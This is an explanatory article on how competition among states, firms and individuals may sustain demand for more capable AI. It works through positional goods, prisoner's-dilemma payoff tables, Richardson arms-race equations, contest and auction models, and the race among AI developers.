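# How competition drives demand for more capable AI

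## What is the argument that competition keeps demand for better AI growing?

One explanation for why people keep wanting more capable AI, meaning AI that performs better and can complete harder and longer tasks, is that they are competing with each other. On this view, much of a capability's value comes from being ahead of others or not falling behind them, and a lead lasts only until the others catch up. Rivalry among states, firms and individuals would then keep demand growing even where existing systems already do the work well enough.

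Nobody has set out the whole argument in one place. Its parts come from the economics of licensing, from game theory, from writing on arms races and from AI companies' accounts of their own business. Put together, they run like this:

1. A more capable AI system gives its user an advantage over rivals.
2. The rivals can obtain the same system, or one as good.
3. Once they have it, the advantage disappears.
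4. A better system then restores an advantage to whoever adopts it.
5. So demand renews itself with each generation of models.

Any step before the conclusion could be false in a given market. For instance, if a leader can keep a system to itself, the lead lasts and nothing forces the leader to buy again. The conclusion also depends on developers continuing to build better systems.

People apply the argument at three levels. States compete for military or economic power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes countries that all improve their weapons and end up in more danger, having gained little.

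Firms can use better AI to gain customers, lower costs or earn higher returns. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) models financial institutions that choose between AI and human-run trading in search of "alpha", the return above the market's. In the model's equilibrium, each institution's spending on AI keeps growing while net alpha stays at zero, because an institution that stops upgrading its systems falls behind competitors that continue. The first AI traders do some good by reducing pricing errors, but adoption in equilibrium goes well past the point where it helps. This result is theoretical and assumes that a trading signal loses value faster as more institutions use AI.

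For individuals, the prize may be a job or a university place. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models research assistants who hope to enter doctoral programmes. Admission works as a tournament, so an applicant's output matters only relative to that of other applicants. A professor who uses AI to raise one assistant's visible output makes every other assistant look slightly worse, and in the model's only equilibrium everyone escalates and ends up worse off.

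### Two agencies and a better model

Suppose two advertising agencies, A and B, have 50 clients each, and each client is worth 1. A developer offers a better AI model for 10. If only one agency buys it, that agency takes 20 clients from the other. If both buy it, neither gains an advantage and each keeps its 50 clients.

| | B does not buy | B buys |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not buy** | A 50, B 50 | A 30, B 60 |
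| **A buys** | A 60, B 30 | A 40, B 40 |

If B doesn't buy, A gets 60 by buying and 50 by not buying. If B buys, A gets 40 by buying and 30 by not buying. A therefore does better by buying, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both buy. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

Yet both would have been better off at 50 than at 40. This happens because of an externality, a loss that one actor's choice causes others and that the actor ignores. When A buys alone, it counts the 20 clients it wins and the 10 it pays, but not the 20 clients B loses. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a result they all like less than mutual restraint. The agencies bear the loss, but the developer takes in 20, and the clients may well get better advertising.

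Now the developer releases another model that has the same price and attracts clients equally well. Both agencies own the old model and again have 50 clients each, so the table still applies and both buy again. After five generations, each agency has paid 50 and still has 50 clients. In practice, the agencies would rarely buy on the same day. A might buy in March and have 70 clients until B catches up in June, which is the cycle in the numbered steps.

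The cycle continues only while the clients a new model attracts are worth more than its price. No one in this market would buy a model that cost 10 and attracted 8 clients, however impressive its test scores.

### The race among users and the race among developers

The agencies buy AI to help them compete for clients, while developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete to supply the models. Either kind of competition could exist without the other. A developer with no competitors could still sell one upgrade after another to both agencies, which would have the same reason to buy. Developers could also outspend each other for years on investors' money, hoping for some later reward, even if their customers weren't competing with one another. States can take part in both kinds of competition, since they use AI in their armed forces and support AI companies in their own countries.

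Money connects the two, because in the example each generation of models earns the developer 20, which it can spend on the next. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), describes a similar loop as a flywheel, though she leaves out the rivalry. Stronger models bring wider adoption, adoption brings revenue, and revenue pays for more computing power and research. By her figures, OpenAI's annual recurring revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, while its computing capacity rose from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts.

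OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (July 2026), also by Friar, repeats the account and names private capital and commercial partnerships as further sources of funds for the race among developers. Neither piece attributes the adoption to rivalry among customers. Several of the uses Friar lists, such as planning a trip or preparing for a doctor's appointment, are not competitive. Her figures are consistent with the idea that users' spending finances the next model, but they don't show how much of that spending comes from competition.

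*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) models sales in which the customers are one another's rivals. It begins with the arsenal that Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles, but they paid Ukraine to dismantle them because they feared that other countries would get them. In the model, how much a buyer will pay depends on who would get the good if that buyer didn't.

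Suppose the developer in the example sold only one licence. A would gain 20 clients by owning it and lose 20 if B owned it. A would pay up to the value of 40 clients if it expected B to buy the licence otherwise, but only up to the value of 20 if it expected the licence to go unsold.

AI developers mostly sell to many customers at once, and under those terms each agency would pay up to 20 whether or not the other buys. The developer could raise its price from 10 to 19, and both agencies would still buy, ending with 31 each. It would collect 38, even though the model had brought the two agencies no new clients between them.

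*How to License Intangible Property* (Katz and Shapiro, 1986) showed that a research lab selling to competing firms may have too strong an incentive to develop an innovation. In the agency example, a developer who can collect 38 will spend 30 to make the model, even if the agencies and their clients together gain less than 30 from it. Competition among users can therefore speed up development even when there is only one developer. Competition also limits demand, though, because firms that compete hard on price earn thin margins and have less to spend on AI.

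The race between developers can have the same structure as the race between agencies. *The gunslinger's dilemma* (Buntz, 2026), a trade-press article, presents a similar table for the large cloud companies. If all of them invest aggressively, they reach "costly parity", but a company that holds back alone risks losing capacity, talent and customers. This table has descriptions where the agencies' table has numbers, so it illustrates the dilemma but doesn't establish that the companies face it. Whether heavy investment is the best response depends on how much a company loses by falling behind and how long demand lasts.

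### From research agenda to open letter

The idea predates the current spending on AI. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda written at Oxford, Dafoe (2018) defined a technology race by its "large gains from relative advantage". He argued that if people came to expect strategic military or economic benefits from advanced AI, a race could plausibly emerge, and the competitors would have reason to give up safety and other values for a better chance of leading. He also listed a slower danger, in which each actor must repeatedly choose between what it values and what it must do to keep up.

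Five years later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* described the race as already under way. Under the heading "AI Race", it discussed both the companies that use AI and those that develop it. It compared companies that decline to adopt AI to a clothing maker with manual looms, and recounted how OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit, changed its structure in 2019 to raise the capital it needed to keep up with better-funded rivals.

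In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies made this argument about their own employers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement about the possibility that AI systems will soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's control. Its signatories write that companies and countries are "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing it deliberately. The statement's page lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026) gives a slightly higher count in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

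These people see the race between developers from the inside, so their testimony deserves some weight. But it is about suppliers and doesn't explain why customers buy. A company also has an interest in believing that its competitors leave it no choice.

### What the argument depends on

Sales figures alone cannot show that competition is driving demand, because buyers with no competitors might have made the same purchases. Suppose the agencies' new model saves each agency 15 in staff time, besides moving clients between them. At a price of 10, each would buy it even without a rival, and if both buy, each ends with 55, which is more than before. Rivalry still raises the most each would pay from 15 to 35, but at a price of 10 it does not change whether they buy.

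The same question arises for states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common assumption that the winner takes everything in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. It argues that even if a country built AGI that followed its owners' intentions, using it would still carry catastrophic risks, including to that country, and these would limit what the country could do with its lead.

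Much also depends on whether rivals respond to one another. If B never buys, and its last 30 clients are loyal enough to stay whatever A does, then A keeps its 70 clients and has no reason to pay for the next model. Demand is renewed only if a competitor catches up, or might, and if competitors can tell roughly where they stand. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) observed that American leaders speak of a race although nobody has defined the finish line, and that experts often cannot say which of two models is smarter. A race without a finish line could go on for a very long time. A government that cannot see its rival's position is also responding to a guess, which may be too high or too low.

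The agencies could agree not to buy, but each would gain 10 by breaking the agreement, so an unenforced promise would do little to stop them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes the same argument about firms that replace workers with AI. In its model, a firm keeps the whole saving from automating a task, but the loss from laid-off workers spending less is spread over all N firms, so each firm bears only 1/N of the loss it causes. Suppose the saving is 4 and the lost spending is 10. With ten firms, each gains 4 and loses only 1 from automating a task itself, so all of them automate, and each ends up 6 worse off per task. Discussion alone cannot prevent this, because automating is still the best choice for each firm even if they all understand the result.

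Danger is different because it can change the payoffs. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that the fact that people are racing does not prove that racing is in their interest. She imagines cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. In the agencies' example, if the model carried an expected loss of 15 for whoever used it, A would get 25 by matching B's purchase and 30 by not matching it, so A would do better not to buy.

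## When is AI capability valued for the lead it gives over others?

Each of the two advertising agencies paid for a model that brought in extra clients only while the other lacked it. Economists call such a product a positional good, meaning that its value to its owner depends on how much of it others have. Few goods are purely positional. If the model also saves staff time, that saving has absolute value because the agency keeps it whatever its rival does, while the clients it wins by being ahead are relative value.

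The difference between absolute and relative value matters for demand because a buyer's need for absolute value can be fully met. Once a model does all of an agency's work as well as anyone could want, only relative value gives the agency a reason to buy a better one.

### From relative needs to positional goods

Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) similarly divided human needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever the situation of others, and relative needs, which they feel only if meeting those needs lifts them above others. Keynes thought that growth could satisfy absolute needs within about a century, leaving people free for non-economic purposes. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, because "the higher the general level, the higher still are they". But he was describing a wish to feel superior, and a company can buy AI to keep its customers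 without having that wish.

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, but never defined it clearly. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs his meaning as scarce goods whose supply can grow little or not at all without a loss of quality. Hirsch's examples include Old Master paintings, leisure land and leadership jobs. As people get richer, more of them want these things and compete for a nearly fixed supply. For jobs, Hirsch described a lengthening obstacle course in which more candidates obtain degrees, employers screen harder, and everyone studies for more years to reach the posts their parents reached with fewer.

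The things people try to win with an AI model are often positional by Hirsch's definition. The model itself is hardly positional, since a developer with enough computing power can serve every customer who wants it.

Robert Frank, whose definition of positional goods most economists now use, emphasized comparison with others. In *The Demand for Unobservable and Other Nonpositional Goods* (1985), he pointed out that we know what cars our acquaintances drive but not what insurance they buy. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), he offered two thought experiments. He reports that most people would choose a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 over a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would choose four weeks of holiday where others have six over two weeks where others have one. He therefore calls housing positional and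 holidays nonpositional, while accepting that in each case people care somewhat about both how much they have and how they rank.

Philosophers usually take their definition of a positional good from a 2006 paper by Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, which calls a good positional if its value to its owners depends on how much of it they have compared with others. The paper's main examples are education, legal representation and political influence, which are all means of winning something else. An early abstract of the paper, in Brighouse's *More on Positional Goods* (2004), adds that some goods have both positional and non-positional value. Health is one, because people want it for its own sake and it also helps them compete for jobs.

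*Priority and Position*, a reply by the philosopher Christopher Freiman, quotes Brighouse and Swift's warning that increasing the total amount of a positional good does not help those who have less of it. If every litigant's lawyer becomes twice as good, the litigant with the worse lawyer is still at a disadvantage.

Tyssedal connects this definition with Hirsch's. People compete over degrees because attractive jobs are fixed in number and rank in education helps decide who gets them. The same reasoning gives a rough test for AI. Users value capability for the lead it gives them when it helps them win a prize that doesn't grow as everyone's capability grows.

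Pagano, in *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*, defines positional goods more narrowly, as goods that one person can consume in a positive amount only if others consume a negative amount. Power is positional in this sense because nobody can dominate unless somebody else is dominated. A football team's three-point lead is likewise its opponent's three-point deficit. A beautiful beach isn't positional, because one person could enjoy it without anyone else being involved.

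This changes the usual rule for how much of a good a society should produce. For an ordinary private good, production should continue until the buyer's benefit from one more unit equals its cost. For a public good such as street lighting, everyone else's benefit counts too. For a positional good, society has to subtract what others lose:

buyer's benefit − sum of others' losses = cost of one more unit

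Buyers of a positional good ignore the value their purchase takes away from others, so they buy too much. National security is a public good for the citizens of one country and can be a positional good between that country and its rival.

### Status and advantage

Several surveys have tried to measure how much people care about rank. The best known is Solnick and Hemenway's *Is More Always Better?* (1998), which put choices like Frank's to 257 faculty, students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. In one choice, respondents could earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the lower income and higher rank. Concern with rank was strongest for attractiveness and a supervisor's praise, and weakest for holidays. The survey also asked about intelligence, but people's feelings about their own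 intelligence are poor evidence of what they would pay for software.

Later surveys produced a similar ordering. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* quotes a 2007 study of a random sample in Sweden, in which income and cars were highly positional while leisure and car safety were not. It also quotes a 2005 study that found considerable concern with rank even for holidays and insurance, though less than for houses and cars. In all these surveys, respondents chose between imaginary worlds and did not have to pay for their choices.

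They also don't separate wanting a bigger house than the neighbours for the pleasure of having it from wanting one because rank brings other things. Frank thinks the second motive causes most of the harm. A family that doesn't keep up with local spending on housing has to send its children to below-average schools, and this would be true even if nobody envied anybody. Tyssedal likewise argues that people who care nothing for status will still compete wastefully for Hirsch's goods, because their supply is fixed.

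For AI, competitive advantage is probably a more important motive than status. Using a more capable model brings status only if other people know about it, and a client seldom knows which model helped to draft a contract. A competitive advantage is just as useful when nobody knows where it came from.

Comparison can also affect demand without rivalry. Tyssedal gives the example of headphones that sound worse once their owner has tried a better pair. People who have used a new AI model may likewise become impatient with the old one and keep upgrading even if they have no competitors. This is a serious alternative explanation for repeated purchases.

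### Buying after the work is done

A small model shows how competition can sustain demand past satiation. Suppose two users each choose how much capability to buy, and each has the utility

u = v(x) + t(x − y) − cx²/2

Here x is the user's capability and y is the rival's. The first term, v(x), is absolute value. The second is relative value, where t is the value of each unit of lead. The last is the cost, which rises faster the more capability the user buys. We measure x from the point of satiation, so v(x) is constant.

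One more unit of x then brings t and adds cx to the cost. The user keeps buying until the two are equal, at x = t/c. With t = 4 and c = 1, each user buys 4 units and pays 8, and neither gains any lead. Leaving out v, which is the same in every case, one user's payoffs are:

| | Rival buys 0 | Rival buys 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **User buys 0** | 0 | −16 |
| **User buys 4** | 8 | −8 |

Buying improves the user's payoff by 8 in either column, so this is another prisoner's dilemma, and both users end at −8. Pagano's rule gives the same answer. An extra unit is worth 4 to its buyer but takes 4 from the rival, so it is worth nothing to them together, and whatever they spend on it is wasted for the pair.

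The total waste depends on how the money would otherwise have been spent. Frank notes that nations would have no arms race if they cared as much about their relative standing in domestic consumption as in weapons, because the standing they lost in consumption would cancel the appeal of having more weapons. If a company would otherwise have spent the same 8 on an advertising battle, buying AI replaces one contest with another and may add no waste.

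*Assume the Positional*, a comment on Frank's work, argues that various mechanisms reduce the waste and that Frank overstates the case for government action. It also notes that his argument depends on winner-take-all markets being widespread. In the model, this dispute is about the size of t. In a market where a small lead wins few customers, t is low and satisfied users buy little.

### Why overinvestment isn't escalation

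Both users in the model overinvest, meaning that they spend more than they would if they could decide together. This isn't an arms race, in which each side builds up in response to the other, because the user's best response, x = t/c, doesn't depend on the rival's purchase, y. If the rival went from 4 units to 40, the user's payoff would fall by 144, but the user would still buy 4.

The same was true of the agencies, which kept spending only because the developer kept releasing new models.

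Spending can grow even if neither user reacts to the other. Each spends t²/(2c) in the model, so if technical progress halves c from 1 to 0.5, each buys 8 units instead of 4 and pays 16 instead of 8. Each is responding only to the lower cost of capability, though an observer who saw both rivals double their budgets might well call it a race.

Escalation occurs only if a rival's gain raises the user's return from buying another unit of capability. (In calculus, the mixed partial derivative of u with respect to x and y must be positive.) Suppose each unit of y adds half a unit to the value of a lead, so t becomes 4 + y/2. With c = 1, the user's best response is now x = 4 + y/2. A user whose rival has 4 units buys 6, and the rival then has a reason to buy more than 4.

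Falling further behind could make a user value extra capability more if each step back does more harm than the last. A company, for example, might lose a few customers over a small gap and nearly all of them over a large one. But a user who has no hope of catching up may see little point in more capability. Models of contests show how far such reactions go and whether they reach a stable point.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model rivalry between countries with the utility m_i − ψm_j, where m_i is a country's own level of AI, m_j is its rival's, and ψ is the "rivalry coefficient". They argue that a country that pauses lowers its relative security.

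Under this utility alone, fiercer rivalry gives a country no more reason to build, because one more unit of m_i is worth 1 whatever the values of ψ and m_j. A higher ψ increases the country's loss from its rival's progress, which gives it a stronger motive to hold the rival back or to propose that both stop.

For example, suppose building m units costs a country m²/2. Each country then builds 1 unit, whatever ψ is. If they decided together, each would build 1 − ψ units, or only a quarter of a unit when ψ is 0.75. The utility can therefore explain why neither country pauses alone and why both might welcome a joint pause. Unless something else in the model links the two countries' choices, though, it can't explain a race in which each advance by one side speeds up the other.

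### Sorting the uses of AI

How much of AI's value is relative varies a great deal from one use to another, and most uses have some of each kind.

| Use | Value that survives when rivals catch up | Value that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research | The cure | Being first to the patent |
| Software | The work the program does | Customers won by having better features |
| Litigation | Quicker and cheaper preparation | Better odds of winning |
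| Weapons | Fewer accidents | Military superiority |

Frank lists medical research as a nonpositional good, and it is one for patients, because a drug works just as well if another laboratory develops a second drug. Laboratories may still race to develop a drug, since only one can be first.

Software is harder to classify because the value of a lead depends on what the software does. A payroll program that pays everyone correctly does its job regardless of what competitors use, but a shopping app can lose customers to a better one. Computer security is closer to weapons because the capability defenders need depends on what attackers have. An improvement on one side makes the next improvement more valuable to the other, which is the condition for escalation.

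Litigation is close to a pure contest while a case is under way. If both sides get better legal research, their chances of winning may hardly change, although the judge might reach a better decision. But much legal work has no opponent. A well-drafted will, for example, is useful regardless of how well other people's wills are drafted.

Weapons are valued mainly for the lead they give over rivals. Frank observes that a country with less to consume than its rival might be uncomfortable, but one that is less well armed could lose its independence. Some military technology still benefits both sides, such as a system that makes them safer by preventing accidental launches.

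Where rank alone decides who wins, a tiny lead can be worth a lot. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model scores best on some measure. Even if all models are converging on the same score, the frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) may stay slightly ahead and win its developer the whole contract. In this example developers compete to supply a model, but lawyers or traders who use the models could face similar contests.

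The paper adds that when chance affects the outcome, a model's value in advance depends on the expected reward. If the evidence and the judge mostly decide a trial, a slightly better model barely changes the odds of winning, and its relative value shrinks as the models become closer in capability.

The lead AI gives over others is plausibly a small part of its total value. People would want the working code, translated documents and perhaps new medicines it produces even if they had no rivals.

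But demand for the next model depends on what it adds. Suppose an existing system does work worth 1,000 to a company, and a better one would do that work no better. In the example with t = 4, the most the company could gain from a lead is 16, which is less than 2% of the total but its only reason to upgrade. The share of value that comes from a lead could also rise over time. A paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) argues that zero-sum contests become more prominent as societies grow richer and satisfy their basic needs.

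The reply works only if the company is satisfied. If each further unit of capability were still worth 10 in better work and only 0.5 in lead, the company would buy 10.5 units at c = 1, and it would buy 10 of them even without rivals. So the dispute depends on whether users still have work that existing models do badly, which is a question about what buyers choose. Companies may also become satisfied one task at a time. A company whose translations are already good enough might buy the next model because it can do the accounts, and would do so even without competitors.

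## How much do rivals spend in a race, and when does it settle?

When rivals respond to each other's spending, their responses can get smaller until the race settles, or larger until something else stops it. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began describing this process in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. He had his first paper on the subject printed privately in 1919, and according to MacTutor's *Lewis Fry Richardson*, it didn't appear more widely until 1935.

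Economists later studied rivalry as a contest, a game in which rivals spend to win a prize and the losers don't get their money back. Contest models are most useful for working out how much rivals spend, while Richardson's equations are most useful for working out whether a race settles. The two approaches predict different changes in spending when capability gets cheaper, which matters for a technology that improves as fast as AI.

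### Richardson's equations

Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out the model for two countries, A and B, with stocks of arms x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation is the rate at which A's stock of arms changes. A arms faster when B has more arms, and k measures how strongly A reacts. A arms more slowly when its own stock is large, because arms are expensive. Richardson called this effect fatigue, and the coefficient a measures it. The last term, g, is a grievance that would lead A to arm even if B had no arms. The second equation describes B in the same way, with l for its reaction, b for its fatigue and h for its grievance.

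The race settles when both stocks stop changing. Suppose the fatigue coefficients a and b are 2 and the grievance terms g and h are 1. If the reaction coefficients k and l are 1, both countries settle at 1 unit of arms, where reaction and grievance together add 2 units a year to each stock and fatigue removes 2. If k and l rise to 1.5, both countries settle at 2 units. At 1.9 they settle at 10 units, so nearly doubling the reaction coefficients from 1 increases arms tenfold. Once k and l exceed 2, both stocks grow without limit.

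The race settles only if ab is greater than kl. Suppose A adds one unit of arms and keeps it. B responds until its own stock is l/b higher. A then wants k/a more for each unit B has added, which comes to kl/(ab). With k = l = 1, each of A's steps is a quarter of the one before, so the additions soon become negligible. With k = l = 3, each step is 2.25 times the one before, so the additions keep growing.

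Whether the race settles depends only on the products kl and ab, so it can settle even if one country reacts strongly, as long as the other reacts weakly enough. If k = 3 and l = 1, A's reaction to B outweighs A's own fatigue, but kl is 3 and ab is 4, so the race still settles, with A spending 5 units and B spending 3.

A few years of rising budgets are poor evidence that a race will never settle, because races that settle and races that don't can look alike early on. Starting from nothing, two countries with k = l = 1.9 each have 0.95 units after a year, while two with k = l = 2.1 each have 1.05. After 20 years, the first two have 8.6 units each and are levelling off, while the second two have 64 each.

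Slow reactions can also destabilize a race that would otherwise settle. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, interpret ab as the two countries' self-restraint and kl as their mutual fear. In their version, each country responds to both stocks as they stood some time ago, so it keeps building after it should have stopped, then cuts back too far. With k = l = 1 in the example, the race settles only if the delay is shorter than about half a year. With a longer delay, the lead passes back and forth between the countries in ever wider swings. Faria and Martynyuk also found that the longest delay that still lets the race settle is a third of what an earlier analysis had calculated.

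Adding a third country makes settling harder. Smith points out that three countries can be unstable together even when each pair would be stable on its own. In the example with k = l = 1, two countries settle at 1 unit each. If a third country joins on the same terms, each country reacts to two rivals, and those reactions cancel out its fatigue of 2. The grievance then adds 1 unit to each country's stock every year indefinitely.

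The equations include nothing that would end a runaway race. Richardson thought exponential growth could lead to war, and Smith adds that in principle it could lead to bankruptcy instead. Richardson (1951) posed the question of a peaceful ending in *Nature*, under the title *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*

Goodwill can stop the race, but only if it comes early enough. Suppose k = l = 3 and each country has goodwill equal in size to its earlier grievance, so g = h = −1. Both countries disarm if they each start with less than 1 unit, but if they each start with more, their reactions to each other outweigh the goodwill and the race escalates without limit.

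Richardson didn't specify what x and y measure. Smith lists military spending, number of warheads and missile accuracy among the possibilities, and sees this vagueness as both a strength and a weakness. The model can fit many kinds of rivalry, including one over AI, but it is hard to say what evidence would refute it. Statistical tests on military spending have given it only limited support.

### Rivals who want a margin

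Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". In *An Optimal Control Model of Arms Races*, Gillespie, Zinnes and colleagues wrote that critics had long objected that the equations left out nations' goals, and they added the goal of a balance of arms. In *Some simple models of arms races* (1964), Intriligator used reaction curves, which give a country's best stock of weapons for each stock its opponent might have.

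We can build a simple model of this kind by supposing that each side wants to be ahead by a margin m. It dislikes missing that margin, and it dislikes spending. Each side then chooses x to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = k(x − y − m)²/2 + cx²/2

Here k measures how much the side minds missing its margin, which is a different quantity from Richardson's k, and c is the cost of capability. The best response is

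x = k(y + m)/(k + c)

Suppose k = 1, c = 1 and m = 10. If B has nothing, A buys 5 units. B's best response to 5 is 7.5, A's best response to 7.5 is 8.75, and their purchases keep rising towards 10. In general, each rival settles at km/c. Neither is then ahead, although each wanted a lead of 10. They stop because one more unit would now cost as much as it is worth to them.

If the cost c then falls to 0.5, A's best response to 10 units is 13.3, and the climb starts again. The two now settle at 20, and another halving of the cost takes them to 40. Each fall in cost has the same effect as a new grievance in Richardson's model. An observer might see decades of growth even though the race comes close to settling after every fall in cost.

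Cheaper capability leaves both rivals worse off here. When c falls from 1 to 0.5, each rival's spending, cx²/2, rises from 50 to 100. Including the loss from missing the margin, each side's total loss rises from 100 to 150, compared with 50 if neither had bought anything. These figures leave out any value the capability has apart from the race, so users who also got useful work out of it might be better off overall.

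The race settles only because each unit costs more than the one before it. Suppose instead that every unit has the same price, p. The best response becomes x = y + m − p/k, so at a price of 4 each side wants to be 6 ahead of the other, however much they both have. They can't both be ahead, so the race continues until one runs out of money. A price of 10 or more would prevent this escalation.

For AI, it matters whether each further step in capability costs more than the last. Smith reports Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator's argument that Richardson's approach fails for military technologies with increasing returns to scale. A race over such a technology may have several levels of spending at which it can settle, and arms control could then move the rivals from a high level to a low one. A country that can't match the dominant power also has more reason to switch to another technology.

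### Spending on a fixed prize

The margin model assumes that rivals only want to be ahead, but in many markets they compete for a prize with a definite value, such as a group of customers. The economist Gordon Tullock modelled this as a contest in which each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A rival that spends 30 while the other spends 10 has a three-in-four chance of winning. The same formula describes a market that rivals divide in proportion to their spending.

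If total spending is S and one rival's part of it is s, another unit of spending raises that rival's chance of winning by (S − s)/S². The rival keeps spending until this gain, multiplied by the prize V, is worth no more than the unit it costs. When n identical rivals all reason this way, each spends

(n − 1)V/n²

For a prize of 100, that gives:

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Each keeps, on average |
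|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

In Tullock's contest, as the number of rivals grows, each spends less but their total spending rises, approaching the value of the prize without reaching it. This differs from Richardson's model, in which a third country could lead all three to arm without limit.

When one competitor spends more, its rival may respond by spending more or less. Suppose A and B are competing for a prize of 100. If B raises its spending from 4 to 25, A's best response rises from 16 to 25. But if B spends 64, A's best response falls back to 16, and if B spends 100, A does best to give up. A large enough lead in spending can therefore discourage competitors, which matters for how leading and trailing AI developers behave.

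Total spending also depends on how much luck affects who wins. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning depends on the square of its spending, so that a small advantage counts for more. Each then spends 50, and together they spend as much as the prize is worth. If the chance depends on the square root instead, each spends 12.5. We should expect less spending on capability where customers can barely tell two models apart or choose between them for reasons other than capability.

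The same contest can show how much of the users' spending goes into the race among developers. Suppose the two advertising agencies compete for clients worth 100 and so spend 50 on AI between them. If two developers compete for that 50 in the same way, they spend 25 in total and keep the other 25. Four developers would spend 37.5 and keep 12.5.

### When the highest bid takes everything

An all-pay auction is a contest without luck, in which the highest bidder wins the whole prize and everyone pays what they bid. The earlier example of a government contract that goes to the best-scoring model is close to this, as long as higher spending reliably produces a better score.

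No pair of fixed bids is stable in such an auction. If B is sure to bid 30 for a prize of 100, A can win by bidding 31, and B would then want to bid 32. Neither would bid more than 100, but if A expects B to bid 100, A does best to bid nothing, and B could then win by bidding 1. In the only equilibrium, both choose their bids at random.

When two identical rivals compete for a prize worth 100, each bids a random amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. A bid of 40 then wins 40% of the time, so it brings in 40 on average and costs 40. Every other bid in that range also breaks even on average, so neither rival can do better by changing its plan. Each spends 50 on average, so expected total spending equals the prize. With more identical rivals, each spends less on average, but the expected total is still 100.

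The actual total can be very different. When two rivals bid in an all-pay auction, their bids add up to more than 100 half the time, even if both have reasoned correctly, and can come close to 200. Investors who see an industry spend more than its market is worth may therefore be wrong to conclude that somebody has miscalculated.

### The dollar auction

In the models so far, rivals either adjust their spending smoothly or choose it once. The game theorist Martin Shubik designed an auction in which rivals bid openly and in turn. The auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay.

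Suppose two bidders are competing for a dollar, and A has bid 90 cents and B has bid 100. If A stops, it loses 90 cents. If it bids 110 and B stops, A pays 110 cents for the dollar and loses only 10. So A bids 110, and B must choose between losing 100 cents and bidding 120 in the hope of losing only 20. Both bidders still have a reason to continue, even though the bidding has passed the value of the prize.

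A has to pay its first 90 cents whatever it does next, so they are a sunk cost. A careful bidder ignores them and compares the extra 20 cents with the dollar it could still win. Raising again is worthwhile if B is more than 20% likely to stop. The same calculation applies at every later turn, so no bid is high enough to end the auction by itself.

In another equilibrium, each bidder stops with a probability of exactly 20% at every turn. On average, four more raises follow any given raise. Most of these auctions are short, but in about one case in nine, ten or more raises follow and cost the bidders at least another two dollars. Two bidders who foresaw this might avoid the escalation, for instance if one opened with a bid high enough to keep the other out.

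Sunk bids prolong the contest because they still count towards the next bid. A needs only 20 cents more to take the lead, while a newcomer would have to pay the full 110. An AI developer is in a similar position if its existing data centres can help train its next model. If chips and research became worthless with every new generation, each generation would be a new contest in which nobody had this advantage.

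People may also keep bidding because they can't bear to accept a loss. This is a mistake, since their earlier bids are gone either way. We can't tell from continued spending after heavy losses whether someone is making this mistake or deciding as the careful bidder does.

### What happens when capability gets cheaper

Suppose the cost of capability halves for everyone. In the dollar auction, this means that the raise needed to retake the lead costs 10 cents instead of 20. For two rivals, the models then give these results:

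| Model | Capability | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Richardson, with fatigue falling from 2 to 1 | No longer settles | Grows without limit |
| Margin | Each side's level rises from 10 to 20 | Rises from 100 to 200 |
| Tullock contest | Doubles | Stays at 50 |
| All-pay auction | Doubles on average | Stays at 100 on average |
| Dollar auction | About twice as many raises | Stays at about $1 on average |

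The result for Richardson's model assumes that x and y measure capability and that fatigue falls in step with the cost of capability. The second assumption may not hold. Smith notes that the fatigue coefficients, a and b, could also represent how fast a country adjusts towards the level it wants, or how slowly its bureaucracy moves, and cheaper arms might not affect either.

In the three contests, total spending depends on the size of the prize. When capability gets cheaper, the rivals buy more of it but spend the same total, because the prize hasn't grown. In the margin model, each side wants to lead by a certain number of units, and the value of that lead has no monetary limit. When the cost of capability falls, it becomes worthwhile to try for that lead again.

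The contest models probably describe firms better, since the revenue available from a group of customers is limited. The margin model may better describe states that fear for their security, because it is hard to assign a value to avoiding defeat. None of these models includes a disaster that would harm both the winner and the loser.

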